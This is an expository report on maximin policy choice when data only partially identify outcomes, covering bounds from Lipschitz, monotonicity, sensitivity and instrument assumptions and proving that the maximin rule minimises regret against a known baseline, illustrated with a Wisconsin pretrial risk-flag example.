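# Maximin policy choice under partial identification, and its relation to regret against a baseline policy

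## The problem: choosing a policy whose value the data cannot settle

Maximin policy choice is a method for choosing between policies when the data leave open how well some of them would work. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each person or case based on observed characteristics, such as a hospital's rule for which patients get surgery. The decision-maker considers every account of the outcomes that fits the data, finds the worst result each policy could have, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best. Most decision-makers already use some policy, called the baseline policy. If they know how well it performs, the maximin choice also minimises the largest possible shortfall relative to the baseline. Econometricians, statisticians and computer scientists have all worked on the method, for use in medicine, criminal justice and business.

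### Policies, outcomes and value

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study a rule from Dane County, Wisconsin, that makes a good running example. At an arrestee's first court hearing, the judge may receive the output of a scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, before deciding on release or bail. One part of the tool adds up points for risk factors, for a total of 0 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of a new violent offence if the total is 4 or more. The two actions are flag and no flag, and the baseline policy is the 4-point threshold. A reasonable question is whether a threshold of 3 or 6 would work better.

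Let the outcome Y be 1 if the arrestee commits no new violent offence while awaiting trial, and 0 otherwise. Each arrestee has two potential outcomes, Y(flag) if flagged and Y(no flag) if not. Both reflect whatever the judge would do in response. Writing the outcomes this way assumes that flagging one person does not affect anyone else's outcome.

Utility measures how good a result is after counting the costs of the action itself. With a 0-or-1 outcome, two numbers are enough to describe the utility of each action a. u(a) is the gain in utility when the outcome is good instead of bad, and c(a) is the utility when the outcome is bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues call c(a) the "cost", although a costly action has a negative c(a). In their flag example, c(flag) is −1, c(no flag) is 0, and u is the same for both actions. They decline to fix u. It depends on how much worse a violent offence is than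 an unnecessary flag, which they regard as a question for the community and its officials.

The value of a policy is the average utility it would produce in the population:

$$V(\pi, m) = E\Big[\sum_a \pi(X,a)\,\{u(a)\,m(a,X) + c(a)\}\Big]$$

X stands for the recorded characteristics of a case (in the example, the points). For a policy π, π(X,a) equals 1 if the policy assigns action a to a case with characteristics X, and 0 if it does not, so for each case the sum over actions keeps only the term for the action the policy assigns. The outcome model m(a,x) is the expected outcome of action a for cases with characteristics x. If the outcome is 0 or 1, this is the share of those cases that would turn out well. E is the average over the population.

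The problem is difficult only because the true outcome model, m, is unknown. A decision-maker who knew m could pick the action with the larger u(a)m(a,x) + c(a) for each kind of case x. This would give the best policy, called the oracle policy.

### Why the data run out

Nobody ever observes both potential outcomes for the same person. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, points out that observing both is logically impossible because the actions exclude each other, so better record-keeping would not help. The econometrician Charles Manski developed much of the theory in this area, and he uses "treatment" for what this report calls an "action".

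The usual solution is to compare similar people who received different actions. If chance decided which arrestees with 5 points got a flag, we could learn from the unflagged ones what happens to 5-point arrestees without a flag. Standard methods apply this idea by weighting each observed case by the inverse of the probability of the action it received, so a case that had a one-in-four chance of receiving its action counts as four cases. These methods require overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action.

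A fixed threshold rules out overlap. Every arrestee with 5 points gets the flag, so the probability of not getting it is zero, and the weighting method would have to divide by that probability. The randomised trial in Dane County did not fix this. It covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the assessment in 948 of them, but the experimenters randomised only whether the judge received the sheet and did not change the scores on it. Such a trial can show what the existing sheet does, but does not by itself show what a sheet with a different threshold would do.

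Ben-Michael and colleagues make the gap explicit by splitting a policy's value into two parts. The part where the new policy agrees with the baseline can be calculated from observed outcomes, but the part where they disagree depends on m for an action that nobody of that kind received. The baseline's value can be calculated entirely from the data because it has no such disagreement with itself.

The missing outcomes are an identification problem, which persists however large the sample, because each additional arrestee under the 4-point rule would bring another missing outcome. A larger sample does reduce sampling error, the chance variation that comes from seeing a thousand arrestees instead of all of them, and this error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with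 the first formal statement of the distinction, in 1949. Koopmans imagined that the analyst already has the full probability distribution of the observations, and asked what would remain unknown.

A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions confine it to a range that is narrower than the logically possible one but wider than a single point. Manski's standard calculation shows how such a range arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of patients get surveillance and 80% of them recover, while 30% get aggressive treatment and 90% of them recover. If everyone got surveillance, the recovery rate would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% plus anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points from the other patients, so it would lie between 56% and 86%. The same arithmetic for aggressive treatment gives 27% to 97%. Each range is as wide as the share of patients who did not get that treatment.

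Subtracting one range from the other shows that aggressive treatment could be anywhere from 59 points worse than surveillance to 41 points better. This range includes zero, and Manski's 1999 paper shows that it always will without further assumptions, so data like these cannot establish on their own which of two treatments is better on average. He concludes that every feasible policy is undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every possible model and better under some. This is why the rest of the theory relies so heavily on assumptions.

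Unobserved confounding, like lack of overlap, leaves a range of possible values for a policy instead of a single number. For example, doctors may give the aggressive treatment to patients who look sicker in ways the records miss. Comparing treated and untreated patients is then misleading, even though every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment.

### Two models, one data set

Go back to the flag, and suppose for simplicity that there are only low scorers and high scorers, half the population each. The current rule flags the high scorers. Among unflagged low scorers 95% commit no violent offence, and among flagged high scorers the figure is 80%. Set u at 10, with a flag costing 1 as before. Someone proposes to stop flagging altogether. Here are two outcome models, again with invented numbers:

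| | High scorers, flagged (observed) | High scorers, not flagged (never observed) | Value of the current rule | Value of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 85% | 8.25 | 9.00 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 60% | 8.25 | 7.75 |

Both models match every observed figure. They differ only in a column that no amount of data from the current rule can fill in, but the proposal is an improvement under model 1 and does harm under model 2. The current rule has the same value in both rows because its value depends only on observed figures.

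Realistic problems have far more than two such models. The model set contains every outcome model that agrees with the observed data and the analyst's assumptions, for instance that success rates change only gradually from one score to the next. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest value over that set.

### Ambiguity and risk

If the decision-maker knew that model 1 had a 70% chance of being right, this would be an ordinary gamble. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known, and "ambiguity" for cases where the decision-maker can list the possibilities but has no probabilities they find credible. The term "ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described a choice between drawing a ball from an urn with a known mix of colours and drawing from one with an unknown mix.

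The terminology is inconsistent. Macroeconomists say "Knightian uncertainty" and climate scientists say "deep uncertainty" for much the same thing as ambiguity. In the older statistical literature, "risk" means the average loss from a decision procedure over repeated samples. Here, ambiguity means that there is a set of possible models with no agreed probabilities over them.

Everyone accepts that a dominated policy should be rejected under ambiguity. There is no uniquely correct choice among the remaining policies, and the theory includes several criteria for choosing. These criteria are easy to compare when the only options are keeping the current rule and flagging nobody.

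The maximin value rule chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, so it keeps the current rule (8.25 against 7.75). The maximin gain rule chooses the policy with the highest worst-case improvement over the baseline, and it also keeps the current rule, since the proposal could lose 0.50. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the oracle policy. It flags nobody, because keeping the flag could forgo 0.75 while dropping it could lose only 0.50. A Bayesian puts subjective probabilities on the models and maximises average value, and so flags nobody if model 1's probability is above 40%. Under what Manski's 1999 paper calls an imputation rule, the planner picks one model that seems reasonable and acts as though it were true. Manski considered this the prevalent practice among applied researchers.

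The first two criteria select the same policy here because the baseline's value is the same under both models. The minimax regret rule, applied to the same four values, selects the other policy.

### Where the idea came from

Abraham Wald introduced the worst-case criterion to statistics. MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, traces minimax decision rules to his 1939 paper, which treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem. Wald worked with losses, so he minimised the maximum loss, whereas later authors maximise the minimum payoff. He endorsed the criterion cautiously, writing in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when a prior distribution over the possibilities does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. He also valued minimax solutions as a tool for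 proving other theorems.

Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and thought that guarding against the lowest absolute payoff was far too pessimistic. He instead measured loss as the gap between the highest payoff available in a given state of the world and the payoff of the chosen act in that state. This gap is now called regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of statistical decision theory for policy choice, describes expected regret as the field's mainstream measure of loss.

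Bounds on unknown quantities have a separate history, going back at least to Ragnar Frisch's work in the 1930s on regressions with badly measured variables. They received little attention for decades. In 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response, but Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski began deriving bounds on treatment effects in 1990 and then asked how a planner should use them. Manski (1996), a working paper on treatment under ambiguity, argued that planners usually lack the knowledge needed to find an optimal rule. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) dates the formal connection between bounds and policy choice to an article of 2000, though his papers from the 1990s already contain much of it. He himself prefers the minimax-regret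 criterion.

Research on learning policies from data added a special role for the policy already in use, particularly in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016). They considered a company or hospital with a batch of records generated by its current strategy and a manager who won't deploy an untested replacement without some guarantee. Their problem runs over many steps, and how each action affects the next situation is unknown. They proposed choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the current one, evaluating both policies under the same model in each comparison. Earlier methods tended either to adopt an entirely new policy or to return the old one unchanged. Petrik and colleagues wanted to change behaviour in the situations where the model was accurate and keep the old behaviour elsewhere.

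Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same criterion for one-off decisions like the flag, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies it when hidden differences between treated and untreated people keep the data from settling a policy's value. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) instead uses plain maximin, selecting rules for who should get access to a programme by their worst-case value among people who would take up the offer. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which covers choices among more than two treatments, lists maximin as the "pessimist" criterion but bases its own method on the loss relative to the unknown best treatment.

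## The set of outcome models consistent with the data

To build the model set, the analyst decides which outcome models are believable, then discards those that conflict with the observed outcomes. The first step largely determines how much the analyst can learn about an untried policy.

### Splitting a policy's value

Write π̃ for the baseline policy, with π̃(X,a) equal to 1 or 0 in the same way as π(X,a). Ben-Michael and colleagues then write the split between the observed and unknown parts of a new policy's value as

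$$V(\pi, m) = E\Big[\sum_a \pi(X,a)\big\{u(a)\,[\tilde\pi(X,a)\,Y + (1-\tilde\pi(X,a))\,m(a,X)] + c(a)\big\}\Big]$$

The term in square brackets equals Y, the recorded outcome, where the two policies assign the same action, and m(a,X) where they differ. If a policy changes the action for 5% of cases, its outcomes are therefore uncertain only in those cases.

Next the analyst chooses a class F of admissible models. F might contain every function that stays between 0 and 1 and changes only gradually with a risk score. The model set M is the part of F that reproduces the observed averages:

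$$M = \{f \in F : f(\tilde\pi(x),x) = E[Y \mid X=x] \text{ for every } x\}$$

Here π̃(x) is the action the baseline takes for cases of kind x. The condition says that a model's prediction for the action actually taken must equal the average outcome actually seen. It requires nothing of the other actions, so only the choice of F restricts those. (This treats the observed averages as exact. In a finite sample they are estimates, and confidence bands take their place.)

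### A two-group example

In one example, a population has two groups of equal size, and each outcome is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Neither action costs anything, so a policy's value is the share of good outcomes. The baseline treats only group 2.

| | Mean outcome if untreated | Mean outcome if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.60 (observed) | unknown |
| Group 2 | unknown | 0.70 (observed) |

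The baseline's value is 0.65, the average of 0.60 and 0.70. The value of treating everyone is 0.35 from group 2 plus half of group 1's unknown treated mean.

The weakest assumption is that outcomes stay within their possible range. Group 1's treated mean could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the value of treating everyone could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that this reproduces Manski's bounds. Such wide ranges rarely support a change of policy, but they can when an action lowers utility by more than it could raise it. In the Dane County example, a flag lowers utility by 1 and a good outcome adds u. If u were below 1, a flag would reduce utility overall even if it prevented every offence, so dropping it would be an improvement under every model.

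### Limits on how outcomes vary between cases

A Lipschitz limit caps how fast the expected outcome of an action can change from one kind of case to another. If λ is the cap per point on a score, the treated outcomes at scores j and k can differ by at most λ times the distance between j and k. Every score at which the baseline treats people therefore puts a floor and a ceiling on the treated outcome at every other score. The highest floor and the lowest ceiling are the bounds:

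$$\max_k\,(\tilde m_k - \lambda|k-j|) \;\le\; m(\text{treat},j) \;\le\; \min_k\,(\tilde m_k + \lambda|k-j|)$$

Here m̃ₖ is the observed mean at score k, and k runs over the scores at which the baseline treats. The same formula applies to the untreated outcome, with that outcome's cap and the scores at which the baseline does not treat.

The two-group example has only one treated mean to extrapolate from, so the arithmetic is short:

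| Assumption about treated outcomes | Group 1's treated mean | Value of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Groups differ by at most 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.625 to 0.775 |
| Groups differ by at most 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.675 to 0.725 |

Treating everyone beats the baseline's 0.65 under every model in the set when the limit is 0.05, but when the limit is 0.15 it wins under some models and loses under others. The change occurs at a limit of 0.10, where group 1's lowest possible treated mean equals its untreated mean of 0.60. We assume throughout that the two groups' untreated means differ by at most 0.15, so group 2's lies between 0.45 and 0.75.

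Lipschitz bounds widen with distance from the observed cases. In a simulation by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the baseline treats everyone with a score of 10 or more, and treatment helps at every score. At scores 4 to 9, every value the bounds allow for the treated outcome is above the observed untreated outcome. Below 4, the range includes the untreated outcome, so the bounds no longer determine whether treatment helps.

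Distance is easy to define for a single score but much harder for a patient with a dozen characteristics. It is unclear, for example, whether a 60-year-old with diabetes is closer to a 75-year-old with diabetes or to a 60-year-old without it. A cap has no definite meaning until the analyst has chosen the characteristics and the distance measure, and Khan and colleagues say that these choices should be based on knowledge of the subject matter.

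The analyst can instead assume monotonicity, which needs no cap and requires only that outcomes move in one direction as a score rises. If flagged arrestees with fewer points do at least as well as flagged arrestees with more, the observed outcome for those flagged at 4 points is a lower bound on the outcome if the court flagged people with 3. The only upper bound is the top of the outcome range, because all the flagged cases have more than 3 points.

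One can also restrict how characteristics combine to affect the outcome. Suppose a court acts only if a person has both a prior conviction and a pending charge. Without action, the observed share of good outcomes is 0.90 for people with neither, 0.80 for those with only the conviction and 0.85 for those with only the charge. An additive model assumes that each characteristic changes this share by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The conviction lowers it by 0.10 and the charge by 0.05, so the share for people with both would be 0.75 without action.

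The additive assumption turns that unknown into a single number, but it restricts the outcomes of acting on the other three combinations much less. The court acted on only one of the four, and one observed mean can't separate the contributions of two facts. In every linear model, the expected outcomes for some combinations of action and characteristics follow exactly from the observed ones, and the rest do not. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* also describes a compromise in which each characteristic has its own additive contribution, subject to its own Lipschitz limit.

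### Limits on unobserved confounding

The methods so far deal with actions that no case of a given kind received. Under unobserved confounding, both actions occur among cases of each kind, but information missing from the data influenced which action each case received.

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how much that hidden information could have mattered. Let e(x) be the probability of treatment for patients with recorded characteristics x, and let e(x,h) be the probability once hidden factors h are taken into account as well. The model assumes that

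$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,h)/(1-e(x,h))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

The fractions e/(1−e) are odds. If half of the patients of a given kind got the treatment, their recorded odds are 1. With Λ = 2, an individual patient's true odds could be between 0.5 and 2, a probability between one third and two thirds. With Λ = 1, the true and recorded probabilities must be equal, so hidden factors had no influence on treatment and ordinary comparisons of treated and untreated patients are valid. Larger values of Λ allow more models. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, describe a limit of 100 as almost assumption-free. At that limit, a patient with recorded odds of 1 could have had a true probability of treatment between about 1% and 99%.

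A limit on treatment odds implies a limit on outcomes. In an invented example, 600 patients look alike on paper, and 200 of the 300 who got the treatment recovered. If Λ = 2, each outcome would have been between half and twice as common among the other 300, if they had been treated, as it was among the treated patients. One third of the treated patients failed to recover, so between one sixth and two thirds of the others would have failed to recover, and between 100 and 250 would have recovered.

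If all 600 had been treated, between 50% and 75% would have recovered. The figure is exactly 67% when Λ = 1, and could be anywhere from 33% to 83% with no limit on Λ.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* gives the general formula for continuous outcomes. To find the lower bound, it ranks the treated patients' outcomes and cuts the ranking at the fraction 1/(1+Λ) from the bottom. When these outcomes stand in for the missing ones, those below the cut get weight Λ and those above it get weight 1/Λ. The cut is at 1/(1+Λ) so that the weights average 1.

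### Bounds from an instrument

An instrument is a variable that changes which action people receive, has no other effect on their outcomes, and is unrelated to the hidden factors. A typical example is a random offer of a place on a training course. The offer affects who gets trained but doesn't fully determine it, since people can decline or find training elsewhere.

Suppose a lottery offers training places to half of a group of job-seekers. Among those with an offer, 60% train, and 70% of the trainees find work. If everyone with an offer had trained, their employment rate would have been between 42% and 82%, depending on how many of the 40% who did not train would have found work. Among those without an offer, only 10% train, and 60% of them find work, which gives a range of 6% to 96%. Because the lottery made the two halves alike, they would have had the same employment rate if everyone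 had trained. That rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 42% and 82%. Pooling the two halves without using the lottery would give a wider range of 24% to 89%.

In symbols, let p(z) be the share who train when the instrument has the value z, and r(z) the success rate among those trainees. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bounds on the treated mean are

$$\max_z\, p(z)\,r(z) \;\le\; E[Y(\text{treat})] \;\le\; \min_z\,\{p(z)\,r(z) + 1 - p(z)\}$$

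D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, gives these bounds separately for each kind of case, along with variants that rest on other assumptions. One variant, due to Manski and John Pepper, does not require the groups to be alike. It assumes only that people at one value of the instrument would do at least as well, on average, as people at the other, which is easier to believe when the instrument was not randomised. For choices among several treatments, *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* uses software that turns a diagram of the assumed causes into a linear optimisation problem and solves it for the narrowest bounds.

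### Choosing the limits

The analyst has to choose λ or Λ with only limited information from the data. For a Lipschitz limit, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the function wherever they can observe it, take the largest jump between neighbouring scores and multiply it by a factor C of at least 1. Setting C = 1 gives the smallest cap consistent with their estimates. Higher values allow steeper changes where there are no observations.

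Data can show that a cap is too small. Khan and colleagues demonstrated this by turning a standard classification dataset on yeast into a decision problem with four actions and a past policy that never took some of them. In the region with data, the fitted outcome model respected a cap of 1 in about 79% of samples of 1,000 cases but in almost no samples of 2,000. It respected a cap of 2 in nearly all samples of 5,000 but violated it in about 90% of samples of 10,000. It never violated caps of 3 or more.

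A cap that passes this check may still be wrong, because the outcomes that matter are outside the region with data. The check isn't possible in the two-group example, which has only one treated mean and so no observed difference to compare with the cap. Raising the cap is safer but restricts the outcome models less. In the yeast data, where each characteristic runs from 0 to 1, a cap of 5 allows two cases that differ by 0.2 on one characteristic to have expected outcomes of 0 and 1, so it places no restriction on outcomes at that distance.

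*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes two common ways to choose Λ. The analyst can leave out each recorded characteristic in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden factors matter about as much as the recorded ones. This gives a sense of scale, but analysts often worry about hidden factors because they suspect that doctors or applicants knew something more important than the recorded characteristics. Alternatively, the analyst can use bounds from an instrument as a reference. For a study of the US Job Training Partnership Act, in which eligibility for training was random, the paper uses the smallest Λ whose lower bound is no higher than the instrument's. This is a firmer basis if the instrument is valid, but its validity is also an assumption.

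No single value of the cap is clearly right, so Khan and colleagues suggest varying it and reporting how the conclusions change. I think this is the most useful way to present such an analysis, because a doctor or a judge can argue with a claim like "treating everyone is an improvement as long as treated outcomes differ by less than 0.10 between the groups." The choice of cap matters because any guarantee based on worst-case values holds only if the true outcome model is in M.

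### Sharp and loose bounds

A bound is valid if the true quantity can't lie beyond it, given the assumptions. It is sharp if no tighter bound is valid. A loose bound is valid but allows values that no model in the set can produce.

Khan and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz bounds above are sharp, meaning that even unlimited data would not allow tighter bounds under the Lipschitz assumption alone. D'Adamo reports that the instrument bounds are sharp if the instrument also pushes everyone in the same direction, so that nobody trains only because they were refused an offer.

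Analysts sometimes accept loose bounds because they are easier to compute. In their Dane County analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues let the effect of showing the judge the assessment range from −1 to 1. The range could in principle be tighter. If 90% of arrestees of a given type commit no violent offence when the judge doesn't see the assessment, showing it can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers mention this refinement but leave it to later work, since the 90% would itself be an estimate.

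A loose bound makes a cautious rule more cautious than its assumptions require. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* and Hess and colleagues both criticize an earlier method by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou for this. That method uses the same limit on treatment odds, but its bound on the improvement over the baseline is loose.

### Unknowns that vary freely and unknowns that are tied together

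So far each unknown has had its own range, but the unknowns may not all be able to reach the bottom of their ranges under the same model. D'Adamo calls a set of models "rectangular" if the unknowns for each kind of case can take any of their possible values regardless of the values for other kinds. The analyst can then find a policy's worst case by finding the worst value for each kind of case separately and averaging the results.

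In the two-group example, one limit applies to treated outcomes and the other to untreated outcomes, so the two unknowns can vary independently within their limits. With both limits at 0.15, group 1's treated mean could be as low as 0.55 and group 2's untreated mean as low as 0.45. A policy that treated only group 1 would then be worth 0.50. If both means took their highest possible values, it would be worth 0.80.

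If treatment is also assumed to have the same effect in both groups, group 1's treated mean minus 0.60 must equal 0.70 minus group 2's untreated mean, so the two unknown means add up to 1.30. Each can still take any value in its old range, but a lower value for one requires a higher value for the other. Treating only group 1 therefore has a value of 0.65 under every model. Calculating its worst case from the separate ranges alone would still give 0.50.

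The additive model for convictions and charges has the same feature. Suppose the court acts only on people with both a conviction and a charge, and their observed mean outcome is 0.70. The mean under action for each of the other three combinations could be as low as 0, but they can't all be 0, because additivity requires the means for "conviction only" and "charge only" to add up to 0.70 plus the mean for "neither". With four equal groups, acting on everyone therefore has a mean outcome of at least 0.35, while combining the separate minimums gives 0.175. Ben-Michael and colleagues knowingly use the larger, rectangular set for such linear models because searching the exact set is harder.

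Lipschitz limits also link the unknown outcomes, but usually one model can still put all of them at their floors. Suppose the observed treated mean is 0.70 at score 4 and can change by at most 0.05 per point. The floors are then 0.65 at score 3 and 0.60 at score 2. These differ by exactly 0.05, so one model can have both. Khan and colleagues call this the "no-interaction property" and prove that it holds for any proper measure of distance, because going through an unobserved case never gives a tighter floor than going directly from an observed one. The property still holds if the analyst also limits the range of the outcomes, but adding monotonicity can make it fail.

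Even where the property holds, it only guarantees that the unknowns can all be at their floors together, or all at their ceilings. A mix of the two may be impossible. For example, putting score 3 at its floor of 0.65 and score 2 at its ceiling of 0.80 would break the cap. So when one unknown counts in a policy's favour and another counts against it, the comparison has to account for the constraints that link them.

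## The maximin rule and why it equals minimising regret against the baseline

The maximin value rule turns a model set into a decision in two steps. The decision-maker takes each policy in turn and looks for the outcome model in M that gives it the lowest value. This is the policy's worst-case value, which Ben-Michael and colleagues write as

$$V^{\inf}(\pi) = \min_{m \in M} V(\pi, m)$$

The decision-maker then picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest:

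$$\pi^{\inf} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{m \in M} V(\pi, m)$$

Π is the policy class, the set of policies the decision-maker is willing to consider. "Arg max" means the policy that attains the maximum, or several policies if they tie. For the Dane County flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues use a class of eight thresholds, from 0, which flags everyone, to 7, which flags nobody because no arrestee can score above 6.

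Each policy is judged by its own worst model, which can differ from one policy to another. For example, treating everyone does worst if treatment works badly in groups that have never had it, while treating nobody does worst if the people who now get treatment would fare badly without it.

### Four policies for two groups

The two-group example allows four policies, and the baseline treats only group 2. The data show group 1's untreated mean (0.60) and group 2's treated mean (0.70). The table gives each policy's worst-case value under three sets of assumptions. The first two keep the earlier limit on untreated outcomes, so group 2's untreated mean is at least 0.45. The third assumes only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

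| Policy | Treated means differ by at most 0.05 | Treated means differ by at most 0.15 | No assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 2 only (baseline) | 0.65 | **0.65** | **0.65** |
| Treat both groups | **0.675** | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| Treat nobody | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| Treat group 1 only | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the 0.05 limit, the rule recommends treating both groups, which guarantees a gain of 0.025 over the baseline. With the 0.15 limit, treating both groups might be worth only 0.625, so the rule keeps the baseline. The rule also keeps the baseline when no assumptions are made, by a much wider margin.

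The baseline's worst-case value is 0.65 in every column because its value does not depend on any unknown outcome. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) describes the baseline as a benchmark. The maximin rule can choose another policy only if that policy's lowest possible value is at least as high as the baseline's actual value. This test is demanding, but a policy passes it in the 0.05 column.

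When no policy passes, the rule keeps the baseline, but this is not evidence that the baseline is good. With the 0.15 limit, treating both groups could gain as much as 0.125 or lose as much as 0.025, and the rule uses only the possible loss. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a similar warning about the parts of the Dane County system that their analysis leaves unchanged.

If the limit is exactly 0.10, treating both groups has a worst-case value of 0.65, the same as the baseline, so the maximin rule allows either choice. But treating both groups does at least as well as the baseline under every model and better under most of them. The baseline is therefore dominated, and a sensible decision-maker would break the tie in favour of treating both groups.

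### Value, gain and regret

A hospital manager could choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, the largest guaranteed improvement on current practice (the baseline), or the smallest worst-case shortfall against it. When the data identify the baseline's value exactly, all three criteria select the same policy.

Let b be the baseline's value, and suppose that V(π̃, m) = b for every model m in M. The worst-case gain of a policy π is then

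$$\min_{m}\{V(\pi,m)-V(\tilde\pi,m)\} = \min_{m}\{V(\pi,m)-b\} = \min_{m}V(\pi,m)-b = V^{\inf}(\pi)-b$$

The first equality replaces the baseline's value with b. The second holds because subtracting the same number from every entry in a list lowers the minimum by that number. The third is the definition of the worst-case value.

Baseline regret is the same difference with the sign reversed, so its worst case is a maximum:

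$$\max_{m}\{V(\tilde\pi,m)-V(\pi,m)\} = \max_{m}\{b-V(\pi,m)\} = b-\min_{m}V(\pi,m) = b-V^{\inf}(\pi)$$

The middle step holds because b − V(π,m) is largest where V(π,m) is smallest.

Each policy now has a worst-case value V^inf(π), a worst-case gain V^inf(π) − b and a worst-case regret b − V^inf(π). Since b is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest worst-case value also has the highest worst-case gain and the lowest worst-case regret. Policies that tie on one of these measures also tie on the other two.

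The problems have the same solutions but different optimal values. With the 0.05 limit, treating both groups has a worst-case value of 0.675, a worst-case gain of 0.025 and a worst-case baseline regret of −0.025. The negative regret means the policy beats the baseline even under the least favourable model. With the 0.15 limit, the rule keeps the baseline, and the three numbers are 0.65, 0 and 0. The worst-case gain is usually the most useful figure to report, because it is the improvement that the change is sure to achieve.

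The premise that does the work is that b is the same under every model in M. Without it, the switch from gain to regret would still be valid, since it only reverses a sign, but neither problem would have to agree with the maximin value rule. The premise holds here because the baseline's value depends only on observed outcomes, which every model in M must reproduce:

$$V(\tilde\pi) = E\Big[\sum_a \tilde\pi(X,a)\{u(a)\,Y + c(a)\}\Big]$$

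The outcome model m does not appear in this formula.

The proof relies only on the baseline's value being known, so regret against any other policy of known value would lead to the same choice. Regret against a policy of unknown value may lead to a different one. For example, the value of treating nobody is uncertain because the data do not show how group 2 would do untreated. Someone who wanted the largest worst-case gain over that policy, with the 0.05 limit, would treat only group 1, which is sure to gain 0.025, because treating both groups might gain nothing. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) studies utilities that weigh gains and losses from treatment differently, which leave policy values uncertain even after a randomised trial. It finds that the choice of comparison policy changes both the objective and the solution.

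### Why the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the maximin policy is at least as good as the baseline if the baseline belongs to the policy class Π and the true outcome model belongs to M. They call this property "population safety" because it assumes the population averages are known exactly and does not yet account for sampling error.

Let m* be the true outcome model. The proof is one line:

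$$V(\tilde\pi, m^*) = V^{\inf}(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; V^{\inf}(\pi^{\inf}) \;\le\; V(\pi^{\inf}, m^*)$$

The equality holds because the data identify the baseline's value, so its worst case is its true value. The first inequality holds because π^inf has the highest worst-case value in Π, which includes the baseline. The second holds because m* is in M, so a policy's value under m* can't be lower than its minimum over M.

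The same line shows that the gain over the baseline is at least V^inf(π^inf) − b. If the 0.05 limit is correct, treating both groups improves on the baseline by at least 0.025, and possibly by as much as 0.075.

The baseline may not be in the policy class. For example, a new regulation might require the same treatment for both groups, leaving only the policies of treating both and treating nobody. With the 0.15 limit, the worst-case value is 0.625 for treating both and 0.525 for treating nobody, so the rule picks treating both. If group 1's true treated mean is 0.55, switching from the baseline to treating both lowers the value from 0.65 to 0.625.

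The equivalence still holds in this case because it doesn't require the baseline to be among the candidate policies. Treating both groups still minimises the worst-case regret against the old policy, but that minimum is now 0.025, so the decision-maker has limited the possible loss but has no assurance of avoiding one. An analyst can easily exclude the baseline by accident, for example by searching only among simple scoring rules when the baseline is a complicated one.

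The other condition fails if the analyst's assumptions rule out the truth. Suppose the analyst adopts the 0.05 limit and recommends treating both groups, but group 1's true treated mean is 0.50. The new policy is then worth 0.60, which is 0.05 less than the baseline, and the analyst could not have detected the mistake from the existing data.

The policy can still beat the baseline when the assumption is wrong. If group 1's true treated mean were 0.62, which also breaks the 0.05 limit, treating both groups would be worth 0.66. That is 0.01 better than the baseline, instead of the guaranteed 0.025. The policy is worse than the baseline only if the true mean is below 0.60.

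Making M too large is safer than making it too small. Adding models to M can lower worst-case values but cannot raise them, and it does not change the baseline's value. The true model stays in the set, so the proof still holds. However, the rule will keep the baseline in some cases where a smaller set that also contains the true model would have justified a change.

### What "safe" covers

Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to the utility function the policy-maker chose and may not hold for people who would choose another. The simplified flag example from the first section, with its two outcome models, shows how much this limitation matters.

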